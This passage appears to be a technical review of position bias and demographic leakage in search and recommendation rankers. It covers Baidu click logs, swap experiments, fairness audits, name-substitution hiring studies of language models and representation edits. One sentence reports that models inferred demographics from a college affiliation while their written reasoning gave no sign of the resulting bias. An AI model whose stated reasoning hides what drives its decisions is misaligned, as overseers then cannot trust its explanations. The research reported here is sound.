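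Spotify's live test did not have that advantage because, as Felekis and colleagues concede, the recorded context almost certainly misses some confounders. They compared the production ranker for personalised playlists with a penalised version of the same size, in an experiment with millions of users. Over two weeks, the penalised version increased track streams by 0.75% and minutes played by 0.50%, and reduced skips by 0.61%. All three confidence intervals exclude zero. The two versions had performed similarly on logged data, so an offline comparison would have missed the improvement. The experiment shows that adding the penalty increased listening, but it had no arm with a different regulariser of similar strength, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing spurious leakage.

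## Evidence from real logs and real rankings

Companies such as Spotify can test a correction on live users, but most other researchers have to work with existing logs or rankings. Baidu-ULTR is the largest public dataset that combines a major search engine's clicks with experts' relevance labels, so it is the main test of whether corrections for position bias work outside simulations. It can't be used to study gender or race because, according to *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, it contains no information about users.

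### Corrections for position bias on Baidu's log

The team that released the log trained a language model on the clicks with four different corrections for position bias. Overall, none did significantly better than the same model with no correction. A 2024 study of the log by Hager and colleagues found problems with those experiments. A random order scored higher than every model the team had tested. More than a fifth of the documents were placeholders, such as entries with only a dash for a title. The team had also taken the propensities for inverse propensity weighting from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's clicks.

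Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders and first checked whether the log contained position bias. They used three versions of *intervention harvesting*, which compares a document's click rates at the different ranks where it appeared for the same query. A fourth method used similar documents instead of identical ones. All four gave similar propensities, which fell steeply from rank 1.

They then trained rankers on 1.8 million sessions and tested them on the experts' labels. These rankers used features from a language model that Hager and colleagues had trained themselves. The table shows DCG@10, which adds up the relevance of the top ten results and gives less weight to lower ranks. Unlike nDCG@10, it can exceed 1 because it isn't divided by the best possible score.

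| How training treats documents | No correction | Best correction |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 7.55 | 7.66 |
| All documents on a page together | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| In pairs, weighted by their effect on the ranking | 8.23 | 8.22 |

Switching from the first row to the third adds 0.69 without any correction, while the corrections add at most 0.11. A random order scores 6.69. BM25, a 1990s formula that matches words in the query to words in the document, scores 9.54, well above every model trained on clicks. The best of the other rankers that had BM25 scores among their inputs reached 7.81.

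Corrections had larger effects when Hager and colleagues used them to train whole language models, but they sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. When training treated documents one at a time, a two-tower model raised DCG@10 from 7.25 to 7.46, while inverse propensity weighting lowered it to 6.30. The best language model scored 8.48 without any correction. Teams in public competitions on the Baidu data reported much higher scores, but *Contextual Dual Learning Algorithm with Listwise Distillation for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2024) attributes their gains to other techniques, such as combining language models with traditional ranking features.

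### Better click predictions, but not better rankings

The corrections did improve click prediction. With the same features as in the table, a two-tower model lowered the prediction loss from 0.221 to 0.213, and the other corrections that predict clicks gave similar gains. Position therefore helps predict clicks even when the model already uses the document's features.

That gain doesn't measure how strongly position causes clicks. Hager and colleagues suspect that Baidu's documents moved between ranks because of context the log doesn't record, rather than at random. If documents tended to move down when they were less attractive, for example, all the harvesting estimates would exaggerate the effect of position. The fourth method could have the same bias, so the agreement between the four is weak evidence that any of them is right.

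Why didn't better click predictions lead to better rankings? Hager and colleagues doubt that the model was unidentified, since four methods gave similar propensities. They find other explanations more plausible:

- Users and experts may disagree about which documents are relevant.
- The clicks concern only the top ten results, while the labelled documents come from the top 1,000, so the test includes many poorer documents than the training data.
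- Baidu's ranker may already have been so good that its clicks were hard to learn from.

Expert labels can also miss leakage, because position can change the scores a great deal without changing the order of the items (this argument is original). nDCG@10 depends only on the order. In the earlier list example, relevant items are truly five times as attractive as irrelevant ones. Training on raw clicks gives a ratio of 8.6, and an excessive correction gives 2. All three ratios put every relevant item above every irrelevant one, so the rankers would have the same nDCG@10. When the logging policy is good, the influence of position often pushes scores in the right direction. A correction that leaves nDCG@10 unchanged may therefore still have removed leakage.

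### Was Baidu's own ranker the cause?

De Haan and Hager tested whether the quality of Baidu's ranker explained the poor results. They trained a model to predict each document's logged position from its features. The model's order matched the logged order with an nDCG@10 of 0.933. Because most lists have only ten documents, even a random order gets 0.705, so the model's score is about three quarters of the way from chance to a perfect copy.

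They then used the imitation to rank the documents that experts had labelled. Its nDCG@10 was 0.353, against 0.317 for a random order. Baidu's ranker therefore probably put relevant documents higher, which is the condition under which the bias tower could absorb relevance. The table shows nDCG@10 for this and the other rankers, with 95% intervals of about ±0.006 or ±0.007.

| Ranker | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
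| Random order | 0.317 |
| Imitation of Baidu's ranker | 0.353 |
| Trained on clicks, no correction | 0.366 |
| Two-tower | 0.375 |
| Two-tower with dropout | 0.369 |
| Two-tower with back-door adjustment | 0.366 |
| Trained on expert labels | 0.539 |

The plain two-tower model did slightly better than no correction. Dropout removed most of that gain, and back-door adjustment removed all of it. De Haan and Hager also grouped the queries by how well the imitation ranked them. If confounding were the problem, the two-tower model should do worse on queries that Baidu's ranker ranked well, but they found no such pattern. They conclude that confounding may not explain the limits of two-tower models.

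The test has several gaps, most of which de Haan and Hager acknowledge. They didn't try gradient reversal. They applied Luo and colleagues' adjustment, which was designed for DLA, to a two-tower model, and had to use predicted positions in place of logging scores. The imitation learned from queries with clicks and may not predict Baidu's ranking of the labelled queries well. If the part of the ranking it couldn't reproduce came from signals missing from the log, no adjustment for the recorded features would remove those signals' influence.

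The simulated gains did not replicate in this test, which used one log and one version of the method. That is fairly good evidence that an operator can't count on those gains, but it doesn't show that position has no influence on the scores.

The largest gap in the table is between the click-trained models and the one trained on expert labels. The expert-trained model has an advantage because it learned from the same kind of judgement used to test it. But its lead was largest on queries where the imitation ranked badly, which suggests that users may also never have seen the best documents for those queries. Correcting for position can't recover clicks on documents that Baidu didn't show.

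### Later work on the same log

The simulations in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, by Hager and colleagues, may explain the missing confounding, because in them a good logging policy doesn't harm a two-tower model that describes users correctly. The paper didn't test this explanation on Baidu's log, though, and nobody knows whether such a model describes Baidu's users correctly.

Later comparisons use different parts of the log, so their scores are hard to compare with the ones above. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) includes both gradient reversal and Luo and colleagues' method among its baselines, but it keeps only the 485,342 sessions with at least ten results and a click in the top ten. This selects on clicks, which are a collider. Suppose users only ever click one result for a query. That result's click rate in the remaining sessions is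 100%, whether users originally clicked it 5% or 50% of the time. The filter preserves comparisons between results on the same page but may distort comparisons between queries.

*A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* reports that its method outperforms earlier corrections on benchmark and industrial datasets. The method takes the part of each item's rank that the features don't explain, multiplies it by each feature, and adds the products to the click model. This requires the unexplained part to vary more for some kinds of item than for others, as it might for new items with little history. The paper finds such differences in common ranking datasets, but the method also needs assumptions about hidden causes that can't be confirmed from a log. Outperforming other corrections also doesn't solve the Baidu puzzle, since most of them do barely better than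 no correction on the Baidu data.

### Resampling a log to reduce dependence

Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation*, change the log instead of the ranker. Their work at the property website Zillow aims to make old data a better guide to how a new ranker would perform. Let E be exposure, C the click and Xʳ the features that reflect a user's preferences. The method has four steps:

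1. Divide the log into groups by the source of bias, such as the hour when the system sent a notification.
2. Give each group a weight and draw a new log, taking more rows from groups with higher weights.
3. On the new log, train one network to estimate I(E; C | Xʳ) and another model to predict clicks.
4. Search for the weights that minimise click prediction loss + λ × I(E; C | Xʳ).

Where it suits the problem, they replace E with the source of bias itself.

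Khatami and colleagues tested the method on Coat, a small public dataset in which 290 users rated coats. It has 6,960 ratings of coats that users chose themselves and 4,640 ratings of randomly assigned coats. The researchers trained a model on the self-selected ratings and evaluated it on different sets. The table shows AUC and recall, the share of liked coats that the model identifies.

| Ratings used for evaluation | AUC | Recall |
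|---|---|---|
| Random coats | 0.791 | 0.221 |
| Self-selected coats | 0.751 | 0.698 |
| Self-selected, inverse propensity weighting | 0.760 | 0.202 |
| Self-selected, evaluated by group | 0.760 | 0.234 |
| Self-selected, resampled | 0.772 | 0.239 |

The aim is to match the first row. Resampling closes about half the gap in AUC, more than either of the other two methods. This is a real test because the randomised ratings show what the corrected figures should have been. But it covers only one small dataset, and the results have no confidence intervals.

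The recall figures are also puzzling. Khatami and colleagues say they altered 10% of the evaluation set. By our calculation, replacing a tenth of the rows could produce the reported changes in recall and precision only if high ratings made up no more than about 11% of the self-selected set. Either high ratings were that rare or the resampled set differed in some other way.

Resampling the training data gave no clear benefit. On randomly chosen coats, the model trained on resampled data had an AUC of 0.788, compared with 0.791 for a model trained on the original ratings.

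The second test used Zillow's notifications. The system limits how many it sends each day and resets the count every morning, so events soon after the reset are more likely to produce a notification. Khatami and colleagues grouped the log by hour and added data from recommendations on Zillow's site, which don't have this problem. They then trained one click model with the hour and one without it, and measured the *Wasserstein distance* between the two distributions of predictions. This distance, which is how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, fell from 0.043 to 0.038.

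That is a drop of about 12%, but it's weak evidence that the hour had less influence. The distance compares the overall distributions of predictions rather than the predictions for each notification. Suppose one model predicts click probabilities of 20% and 40% for two notifications, and adding the hour swaps them. The distance would be zero even though the hour greatly changed both predictions. Some of the drop could also come from the added data.

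A more useful check compared clicks with saves. Users can save items both on and off the site, and Khatami and colleagues consider saves less biased than clicks. The distance between predictions for clicked items and saved items fell from 0.099 to 0.070. Unlike the Coat test, this one had no randomised data for judging how large either distance should have been.

### Auditing a ranking from the outside

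An auditor who suspects that a hiring system favours men may have only a list of candidates, their features and their ranks. Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, propose an audit for this situation, which they call CONDOR. It tests whether the ranking depends on a protected attribute among people with the same task-relevant features:

1. Measure how similar each pair of people is in their features, in their protected attributes and in their ranks.
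2. Use a nonlinear regression to remove from the ranks and protected attributes whatever the features can predict.
3. Measure how strongly the remainders depend on each other with *distance correlation*, which also detects nonlinear relationships. The result is a score from 0 to 1.
4. Generate artificial protected attributes from the features alone and recompute the score. Repeat this 1,000 times.

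The p-value is the share of artificial scores that are at least as high as the real one. If it is 0.05 or lower, the auditor rejects *conditional independence*. A second test checks for dependence without taking the features into account. Ferrara and colleagues interpret the two results together:

| | Independent given the features | Dependent given the features |
|---|---|---|
| Independent overall | No influence | Causally impossible |
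| Dependent overall | Indirect influence | Direct influence |

They prove this reading under three assumptions: the features affect the ranking, the ranking doesn't affect the features, and nothing causes the protected attribute.

In simulations with 1,000 people, CONDOR detected direct influence when it was present and usually avoided false alarms. When the researchers replaced the protected attribute in real data with random noise, CONDOR correctly found no dependence, while two of the three other methods found some. One comparison is hard to interpret because the paper contradicts itself about an extreme setting, describing the features as containing no protected information and also as containing all of it.

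The tests on COMPAS, with 6,172 defendants, show that the audit can miss direct influence. Ferrara and colleagues built rankings from a weighted mix of two scores, one predicted from task-relevant features and one from protected attributes. The audit reported no influence when the protected score had a weight below 0.5. They call this correct, but any weight above zero is direct influence by design. The weight may overstate the influence, since a score based on one or two attributes probably varies less than one based on nine features. Even so, passing the audit is weaker evidence of fairness than they suggest.

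Finally, they applied the audit to five real datasets:

| Dataset | People | Task-relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 12 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,172 | 9 |
| Law school | 20,798 | 2 |
| Student performance | 1,044 | 30 |
| Stress level | 50,000 | 9 |

Most protected attributes fell in the "no influence" cell, while race in the Adult data fell in the "direct influence" cell. Ferrara and colleagues ranked people by the outcome recorded in each dataset, such as whether they had a high income, rather than using a hidden ranking system. The Adult result is therefore evidence that race and income were related among people with similar recorded features, not evidence about a ranking algorithm.

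### When the audit gives the wrong answer

The analysis in this part is original. The cell marked "causally impossible" is possible when two influences cancel. In the earlier linear example, the score 0.5M − 0.4S has no total leakage from the sensitive variable S because it equals half the noise in the mediator M, which is independent of S. But among people with the same M, the score falls by 0.4 for each one-unit increase in S. Ferrara and colleagues overlook this case in their proof because they assume that every open path produces a dependence. An auditor who dismissed this result as an error would miss a direct influence.

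A ranker can also use gender directly and still pass the conditional test. If the features include membership of a society that admits all the women and none of the men, they already reveal gender, so gender adds no further information. The auditor would then classify gender's influence as indirect.

An unmeasured mediator causes the opposite mistake, making indirect influence look direct. If gender affects the scores through writing style and the auditor has no record of the writing, the auditor will find direct influence even if the ranker never used gender.

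Hidden inputs can mislead the auditor even when gender has no effect on them. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and half of each group pass a skills test. The ranker gives one point for passing the test and one for having been promoted in a previous job. It ignores gender, but previous employers favoured men:

| | Passed the test | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Men promoted | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
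| Women promoted | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

The auditor can see promotions but not test results. Among promoted candidates, 64% of men (90 of 140) and 83% of women (50 of 60) passed the test. Among the rest, 17% of men and 36% of women passed. Women therefore score 0.19 points higher on average than men with the same promotion record. Overall, men average 1.2 points and women 0.8. Gender and rank are statistically dependent whether or not the auditor conditions on the features, so the auditor concludes that gender directly influences rank.

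It has none. Promotion is a collider, because both gender and skill affect it. A woman needed more skill than a man to be promoted, so comparing people with the same record creates a link between gender and skill. Ferrara and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the ranker's only inputs are the recorded features and the protected attribute, but an outside auditor usually can't check this assumption.

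Selection can create the same link before anyone analyses the data. If an earlier system kept every man but only the women who had passed the test, then half the men and all the women left in the data would have passed it. A new ranker that scored only the test would put women higher, and an auditor without the test results would again find a direct influence of gender.

These errors affect the estimated size of the influence as well as its label. In the promotion example, the true direct influence is zero and the indirect influence lowers women's scores by 0.4 points, but the comparison within promotion records shows a 0.19-point advantage for women. More candidates would make that figure more precise but no closer to either true value. CONDOR's score doesn't measure the size of the influence through a route, and Ferrara and colleagues warn against comparing the score across datasets because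 it depends on their scale and variance.

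## Evidence from randomised rankings and edited inputs

The audit in the promotion example wrongly found a direct influence of gender, because men and women with the same promotion record differed in skill. An experiment avoids this error. If the auditor could rerun the ranker on one application with only the gender changed, the candidate's skill and score would both stay the same, and the auditor would correctly report no direct influence.

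Researchers intervene at different points in a ranking system, and what they learn depends on the point they choose:

| What they change | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| An item's position on the page | Everything position does to clicks, through examination, trust or any other route |
| A signal of the attribute in the input, such as a name | The model's response to that signal |
| The part of the representation that encodes the attribute | Whether the score uses that part |

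### Shuffles and swaps

A full shuffle makes the average relevance equal at every position, but a few swaps can achieve the same thing with less disruption. Joachims and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles. Before showing each ranking, they swapped the top result with the one at a random rank from 1 to 21. The same documents then appeared at rank 1 and at rank k, so their relevance cancels:

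θₖ / θ₁ = click rate of top documents moved to rank k ÷ click rate of top documents left at rank 1

The estimated propensity fell to about 0.12 of its value at rank 1. This estimate is not purely experimental because, to reduce noise, it blends the swap results with the overall click rate at each rank. That click rate also reflects the ranker placing better documents higher, so the blending probably overstated the effect of position. Even so, a ranker trained with these propensities beat the hand-tuned production ranker in a live comparison.

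In *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018) measured how much such experiments worsened results for users of an email search and a file search. They compared a full shuffle of the top results with swaps of neighbouring results. The table shows the change in mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score per click when a click at rank 1 scores 1, a click at rank 2 scores 1/2, and so on.

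| Change to the ranking | Email | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the top three (email) or top five (files) | −13.9% | −31.0% |
| Swap ranks 1 and 2 | −6.8% | −12.4% |
| Swap ranks 2 and 3 | −0.6% | +3.8% |

The changes in the last row, and those for swaps further down, are not statistically significant. The measure also covers only searches that ended in a click, so it misses people who gave up.

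Swapping neighbouring results gives the ratio of examination rates between each rank and the next, and multiplying these ratios gives the whole curve. If users examine rank 2 half as often as rank 1, and rank 3 four fifths as often as rank 2, they examine rank 3 two fifths as often as rank 1. In both services, the curve from swaps closely matched the curve from full shuffling.

Swaps can also compare items instead of positions. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* used them this way on arXiv's search engine and concluded that the engine's top three results were, on average, in the right order.

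### A live marketplace

*Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) describes a swap experiment at Thumbtack, a marketplace for hiring plumbers, dog walkers and other professionals. The experiment included half of all visitors. For each of them, the system picked one of eleven pairs to swap: ranks 1 and 2, ranks 2 and 3, and so on to 10 and 11, plus 11 and 19.

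The effect of position fell steeply over the first few ranks and then flattened. It was slightly higher at rank 10, the last on the page, than at rank 9, and fell only a little between ranks 11 and 19.

In the programme, the share of visitors who contacted a professional was 0.47% lower than among other visitors, and the share who found a match was 0.46% lower. Neither drop was statistically significant. The average drops were small partly because the system selected the harmful swap, that of the top pair, for only one visitor in eleven. If those swaps caused the whole loss, they reduced contacts by about 5% among the visitors who were due to see them.

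Thumbtack's ranker used each professional's past contact rate as an input, so position could affect the scores without any change to the model's parameters. A professional shown at the top gets more contacts, which raises their contact rate and then their next score. Thumbtack had already been correcting these rates for position, but with weights taken from ordinary logs. The swaps showed that those weights greatly exaggerated the effect of position, so the ranker had been giving too much credit for contacts at low ranks.

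A new ranker with rates corrected using the swap results raised the share of visitors who made contact by 1.6% and the share who found a match by 1.7%. A later version that also used inverse propensity weighting added 0.7% and 0.9%. Visitors saw the old or new ranker at random, so the releases caused the gains, but both included other new features that may have contributed. Unlike the Baidu comparisons, these results are evidence that correcting for position can help a live system when the propensities come from an experiment.

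### Raw click rates exaggerate the effect of position

Like Thumbtack, Wang and colleagues found that raw click rates fell more steeply with rank than the propensities estimated from swaps did. The list example shows the same exaggeration, with a raw ratio of 6.6 and a true ratio of 2.

Airbnb provides an extreme case. *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb* (2024) reports that shuffling the results of ordinary searches can reduce bookings by 8%. Map searches show listings as pins, with no top or bottom, and shuffling their top results in Airbnb's mobile apps made no difference. Yet click rates on the map declined with rank, probably because higher-ranked listings are better. An analyst with only the click log would therefore see a position effect where there was probably none.

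### Experiments already in the log

An operator who compares rankers in an A/B test has already run many swaps. If ranker A puts a document at rank 1 and ranker B puts it at rank 2, randomly assigning searches to rankers also randomises the document's rank. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2018) introduced intervention harvesting, which uses these differences. Hager and colleagues later applied the method to Baidu's log. The 2018 version doesn't require the same query to occur twice, because the analyst can work out where each ranker would have put the document.

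One ranker may handle far more searches than another, so Agarwal and colleagues divide each document's clicks at a rank by the number of times the rankers put it there, as in the reweighting described earlier. Each document then counts equally at both ranks.

They tested this against real swaps on two systems:

- On arXiv's search engine, they collected about 53,000 queries, half for swaps and half for harvesting from three rankers. The two curves were similar, and harvesting gave the more precise one. Only 7% of documents had the same rank under all three rankers, so nearly every document was informative.
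- On Google Drive, they used 877,689 queries from an A/B test of two rankers. The rankers gave the same top five results for three quarters of the queries, but the estimates still came close to those from swaps.

The same comparison casts doubt on estimates from ordinary clicks. Wang and colleagues' method, like DLA, estimates relevance and propensities together. On email search, a ranker trained with its propensities gained 1.95% over one trained without correction, nearly as much as the 2.14% gained with propensities from swaps. But on Google Drive, Agarwal and colleagues found the method's estimates substantially wrong, though less wrong than raw click rates.

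Harvesting requires each ranker to receive the same mix of queries and users, which an A/B test ensures. Last year's ranker and this year's may not meet this requirement, because the users or their interests may have changed in between.

### What a swap combines

A swap measures the total effect of position, which may include more than whether users examine a result. Thumbtack's logs record scrolling. Even when users had viewed the first ten professionals, contacts fell more sharply with rank than the company's estimate of quality did. One possible reason is that users trust the ranking.

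If trust affects clicks, the measured ratio of click rates depends on which items the experimenter swaps. In the earlier trust example, users who examine an irrelevant result click it 30% of the time on top and 10% below, but they click a relevant one 50% of the time in both places. Suppose they examine 80% of items on top and 40% below. Swapping relevant items then gives a ratio of 0.40/0.20 = 2, which is the true examination ratio, while swapping irrelevant items gives 0.24/0.04 = 6.

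Shuffles and swaps move different mixtures of items, so their matching results in email and file search are some evidence against strong trust bias. However, *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2021) cites an analysis of file and email search in which a click model with trust fitted better than one without it. A small trust effect could explain both results.

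Oosterhuis and de Rijke also show how to learn from a log during which the operator changed the ranking. Suppose users examined an item 1% of the time in the first half of the log and 99% in the second. Dividing each click by the probability of examination at that moment gives an early click a weight of 100, so one chance click can dominate the estimate. Their estimator divides by the average probability over the whole log, 50%, which gives every click a weight of 2. Both methods are correct on average, but theirs is far less noisy. They tested it on simulated clicks.

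### Public logs with random exposure

Researchers without a live system can use a few public logs that contain randomised results. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) uses 166,039 hotel searches on Expedia from 2012 and 2013. Expedia ordered the hotels randomly in 51,510 of them. *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026) uses these randomly ordered searches to estimate position effects without confounding.

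Every random search in that sample has at least one click. As with the filtered Baidu sessions, this selects on a collider but leaves comparisons between ranks intact.

*KuaiRand* (2022) presents data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, which inserted randomly chosen videos into users' normal feeds for two weeks without telling them. Researchers can use the data to study how people respond to videos that the recommender did not choose for them. They can't measure the effect of position, because the public data don't include each video's place in the list.

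*When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared random insertions with normal recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. Users watched an average of 34% of a video's length when the system recommended it and 13% when it was inserted at random. Much of this gap comes from a general rise across categories. The 38 content categories ranked similarly in both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.78 and seven of the same categories in the top ten. Comparisons between categories based on the normal log would therefore contain moderate errors, while predictions of how much users would watch of a randomly inserted video would be too high by a factor of 2.5.

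Random exposure can also be permanent. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a production recommender that keeps inserting random items and trains part of its model on the responses, so that its estimates stay current as users' interests change.

### The same résumé with another name

Experiments on protected attributes usually change a name, a design that comes from studies of human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out nearly 5,000 made-up résumés. Those with White-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks.

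In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) applied the design to three language models that turn text into vectors. A ranker built on such a model scores a résumé by how similar its vector is to the job description's. They used more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations, and varied the names on the résumés. The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%.

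These percentages are shares of tests, so they don't measure how large the advantage was. Among 10,000 selected résumés, even a split of 51% to 49% is statistically significant. Wilson and Caliskan also found that résumé length and how often a name appears in written text affected selection. Part of the apparent effect of race may therefore be due to how rare the names are.

Studies of chat models, which generate a score or a choice as text, have found different patterns:

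- An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomised identities. Women got higher scores than similar men, and Black men got lower ones. At a given cutoff, the differences would change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.
- Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two candidates in 70 professions. They chose the one with a female name 56.9% of the time.
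- Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no bias in bare test prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

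The models in Rozado's study also chose the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time. Position can therefore be a nuisance variable when a language model compares candidates, so a name experiment has to balance the order of candidates as well as their names.

These studies differ in the direction of the bias they found, and in their models, prompts and tasks. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results are good evidence that names can change scores, but an operator can't use them to predict which group a newer system will favour. To find that out, the operator would have to repeat the experiment on that system with its real prompts.

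### The effect of a name and the effect of a life

Changing only the name on a résumé is like changing S with career history M held fixed in the earlier linear example, score = 0.1S + 0.5M. This measures the direct effect of 0.1 but not the 0.4 that passes through career history, so a ranker can pass a name test perfectly and still penalise every career break.

The test can also miss a direct response to gender if the model infers gender from something else on the page. Karvonen and Marks found that models can infer demographics from a college affiliation, and that the models' written reasoning gave no sign of the resulting bias. A name may also suggest age, class or religion as well as race, so a difference in results between two names is not necessarily due to race alone.

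Measuring how living as a woman affects a person's career would require changing the person's gender and observing the career that follows. Nobody can do this, and some philosophers doubt that the question makes sense.

### Can race or gender be a cause?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to putting sex in a causal graph at all. A structural causal model is *modular*, meaning that we can change one equation and leave the others as they are. Drawing an arrow from sex to career breaks therefore means assuming that the two are separate and that we could cut the link without changing what sex is. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. For example, if being expected to care for children is part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, that expectation is not a separate effect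 of being a woman.

They compare this with the wrong question about discrimination, which is what would happen to a person if their sex were switched and everything else stayed the same. They would ask instead how the social meaning of the group would change if those features of its status were different.

Defenders of causal analysis have several answers. Pearl holds that a model can define the effect of a variable nobody can manipulate, just as physicists can discuss the moon's effect on the tides. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), Greiner and Rubin proposed studying the decision-maker's perception of race, which an experimenter can change. In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Sen and Wasow divide race into components, such as names, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which can be changed separately. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of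 Racial Discrimination* (2022), Weinberger defends a causal reading of experiments that change only the signal of race.

Much of this dispute doesn't affect a name test, because a name is a string of characters and its effect on a score is well defined whatever race is. The dispute matters for what we call the result and, above all, for indirect leakage. The 0.4 in the linear example measures an effect only if we can separate gender from the career it is supposed to cause. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, we can't, and the 0.4 describes only a disparity. Display position doesn't raise this problem, because an item stays the same wherever it appears.

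### Information a probe can read

A name test examines only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also test whether the representation encodes the attribute and whether the score depends on it. They usually test the first with a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict the attribute from the representation. A successful probe demonstrates observational leakage, but the score may not depend on the information the probe uses.

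Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, show how much information can be recovered from text vectors, though they studied item identity rather than gender or race. A recommender may share vectors computed from descriptions of its films while keeping the text private. An attacker can try to identify the films by computing vectors for publicly known films with the same language model and finding the closest match. Among 1,000 films, an attacker who had only the titles reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.91 with one of the models, even though the shared vectors came from plot descriptions alone. Random guessing would score below 0.01.

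They then had a language model rewrite the descriptions without titles, actors or other identifying names. Among 5,000 films, the title attack fell from 0.86 to 0.08, but an attacker with independently written descriptions still reached 0.33. Predictions of users' ratings also got worse. The rewriting had removed actors and directors, which affect whether people like a film, so the worse predictions do not show that the ratings model had used the films' identities.

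### Information the score uses

To find out what the score uses, researchers edit the representation and compute the score again. Let h be the representation, v a direction of length 1 along which the two groups differ, and m the midpoint between the groups' averages. The edit moves every candidate to the midpoint along v and changes nothing else:

h′ = h − ((h − m) · v) v

If the score is a weighted sum w · h, the edit changes it by −(w · v) × ((h − m) · v). When w · v is zero, the edit doesn't change the score, however well a probe can predict the attribute.

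For example, suppose a representation contains two unrelated numbers, gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and skill. A probe can predict gender perfectly from this representation. Removing the gender direction leaves the scores unchanged if the score is skill alone, but if the score is skill + 0.2 × gender, it removes a gap of 0.4 between equally skilled men and women.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) removed grammatical properties from a model's representations. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it harmed the model's predictions. A probe's success in reading an attribute is therefore a reason to run the edit, which is still needed to test whether the model uses that attribute.

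Karvonen and Marks used such an edit to reduce the bias in their hiring tests. They found the directions for race and gender with a simple synthetic dataset, then neutralised them while the models evaluated realistic applications. The differences in interview rates had reached 12% before the edit. Afterwards they were below 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all, and the models' general performance changed little. The edit requires access to a model's internals, so they applied it only to open models.

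Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. Gemma 2B, a small model, admitted 26% more White than Black applicants in a simulated admissions task. Averaging out the part of its representation that encoded race reduced the bias by 37–57%. The race representation changed with the format of the prompt, so an edit learned in one setting might not work in another. The two papers differed in their models and in how they found the directions, and either could explain the difference in results.

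An edit that doesn't change the score is also ambiguous. The model may not use the attribute, or it may encode the attribute in a second place that the edit missed.

### When the edit removes too much

A successful edit can also mislead (this analysis is original). In the earlier two-number representation, for example, men's skill scores might average 0.5 and women's −0.5, perhaps because of unequal training. If the ranker scores skill alone, gender has no direct influence.

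An analyst who takes the difference between the groups' averages gets the direction (2, 1), which mixes gender with skill. Removing it turns the score from skill into

0.8 × skill − 0.4 × gender

The edit removes the average gap of 1 point by adding a direct influence of gender in the opposite direction, so a woman now scores 0.8 points more than a man with the same skill. The original ranker did not use gender directly, but the analyst may conclude that it did because the gap disappears. The earlier linear score with no total leakage had the same kind of compensation.

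The analyst can avoid this by finding the direction from copies of the same résumé that differ only in the name. If the model doesn't infer skill from the name, the direction is then (1, 0), and removing it leaves every score unchanged, so the 1-point gap remains.
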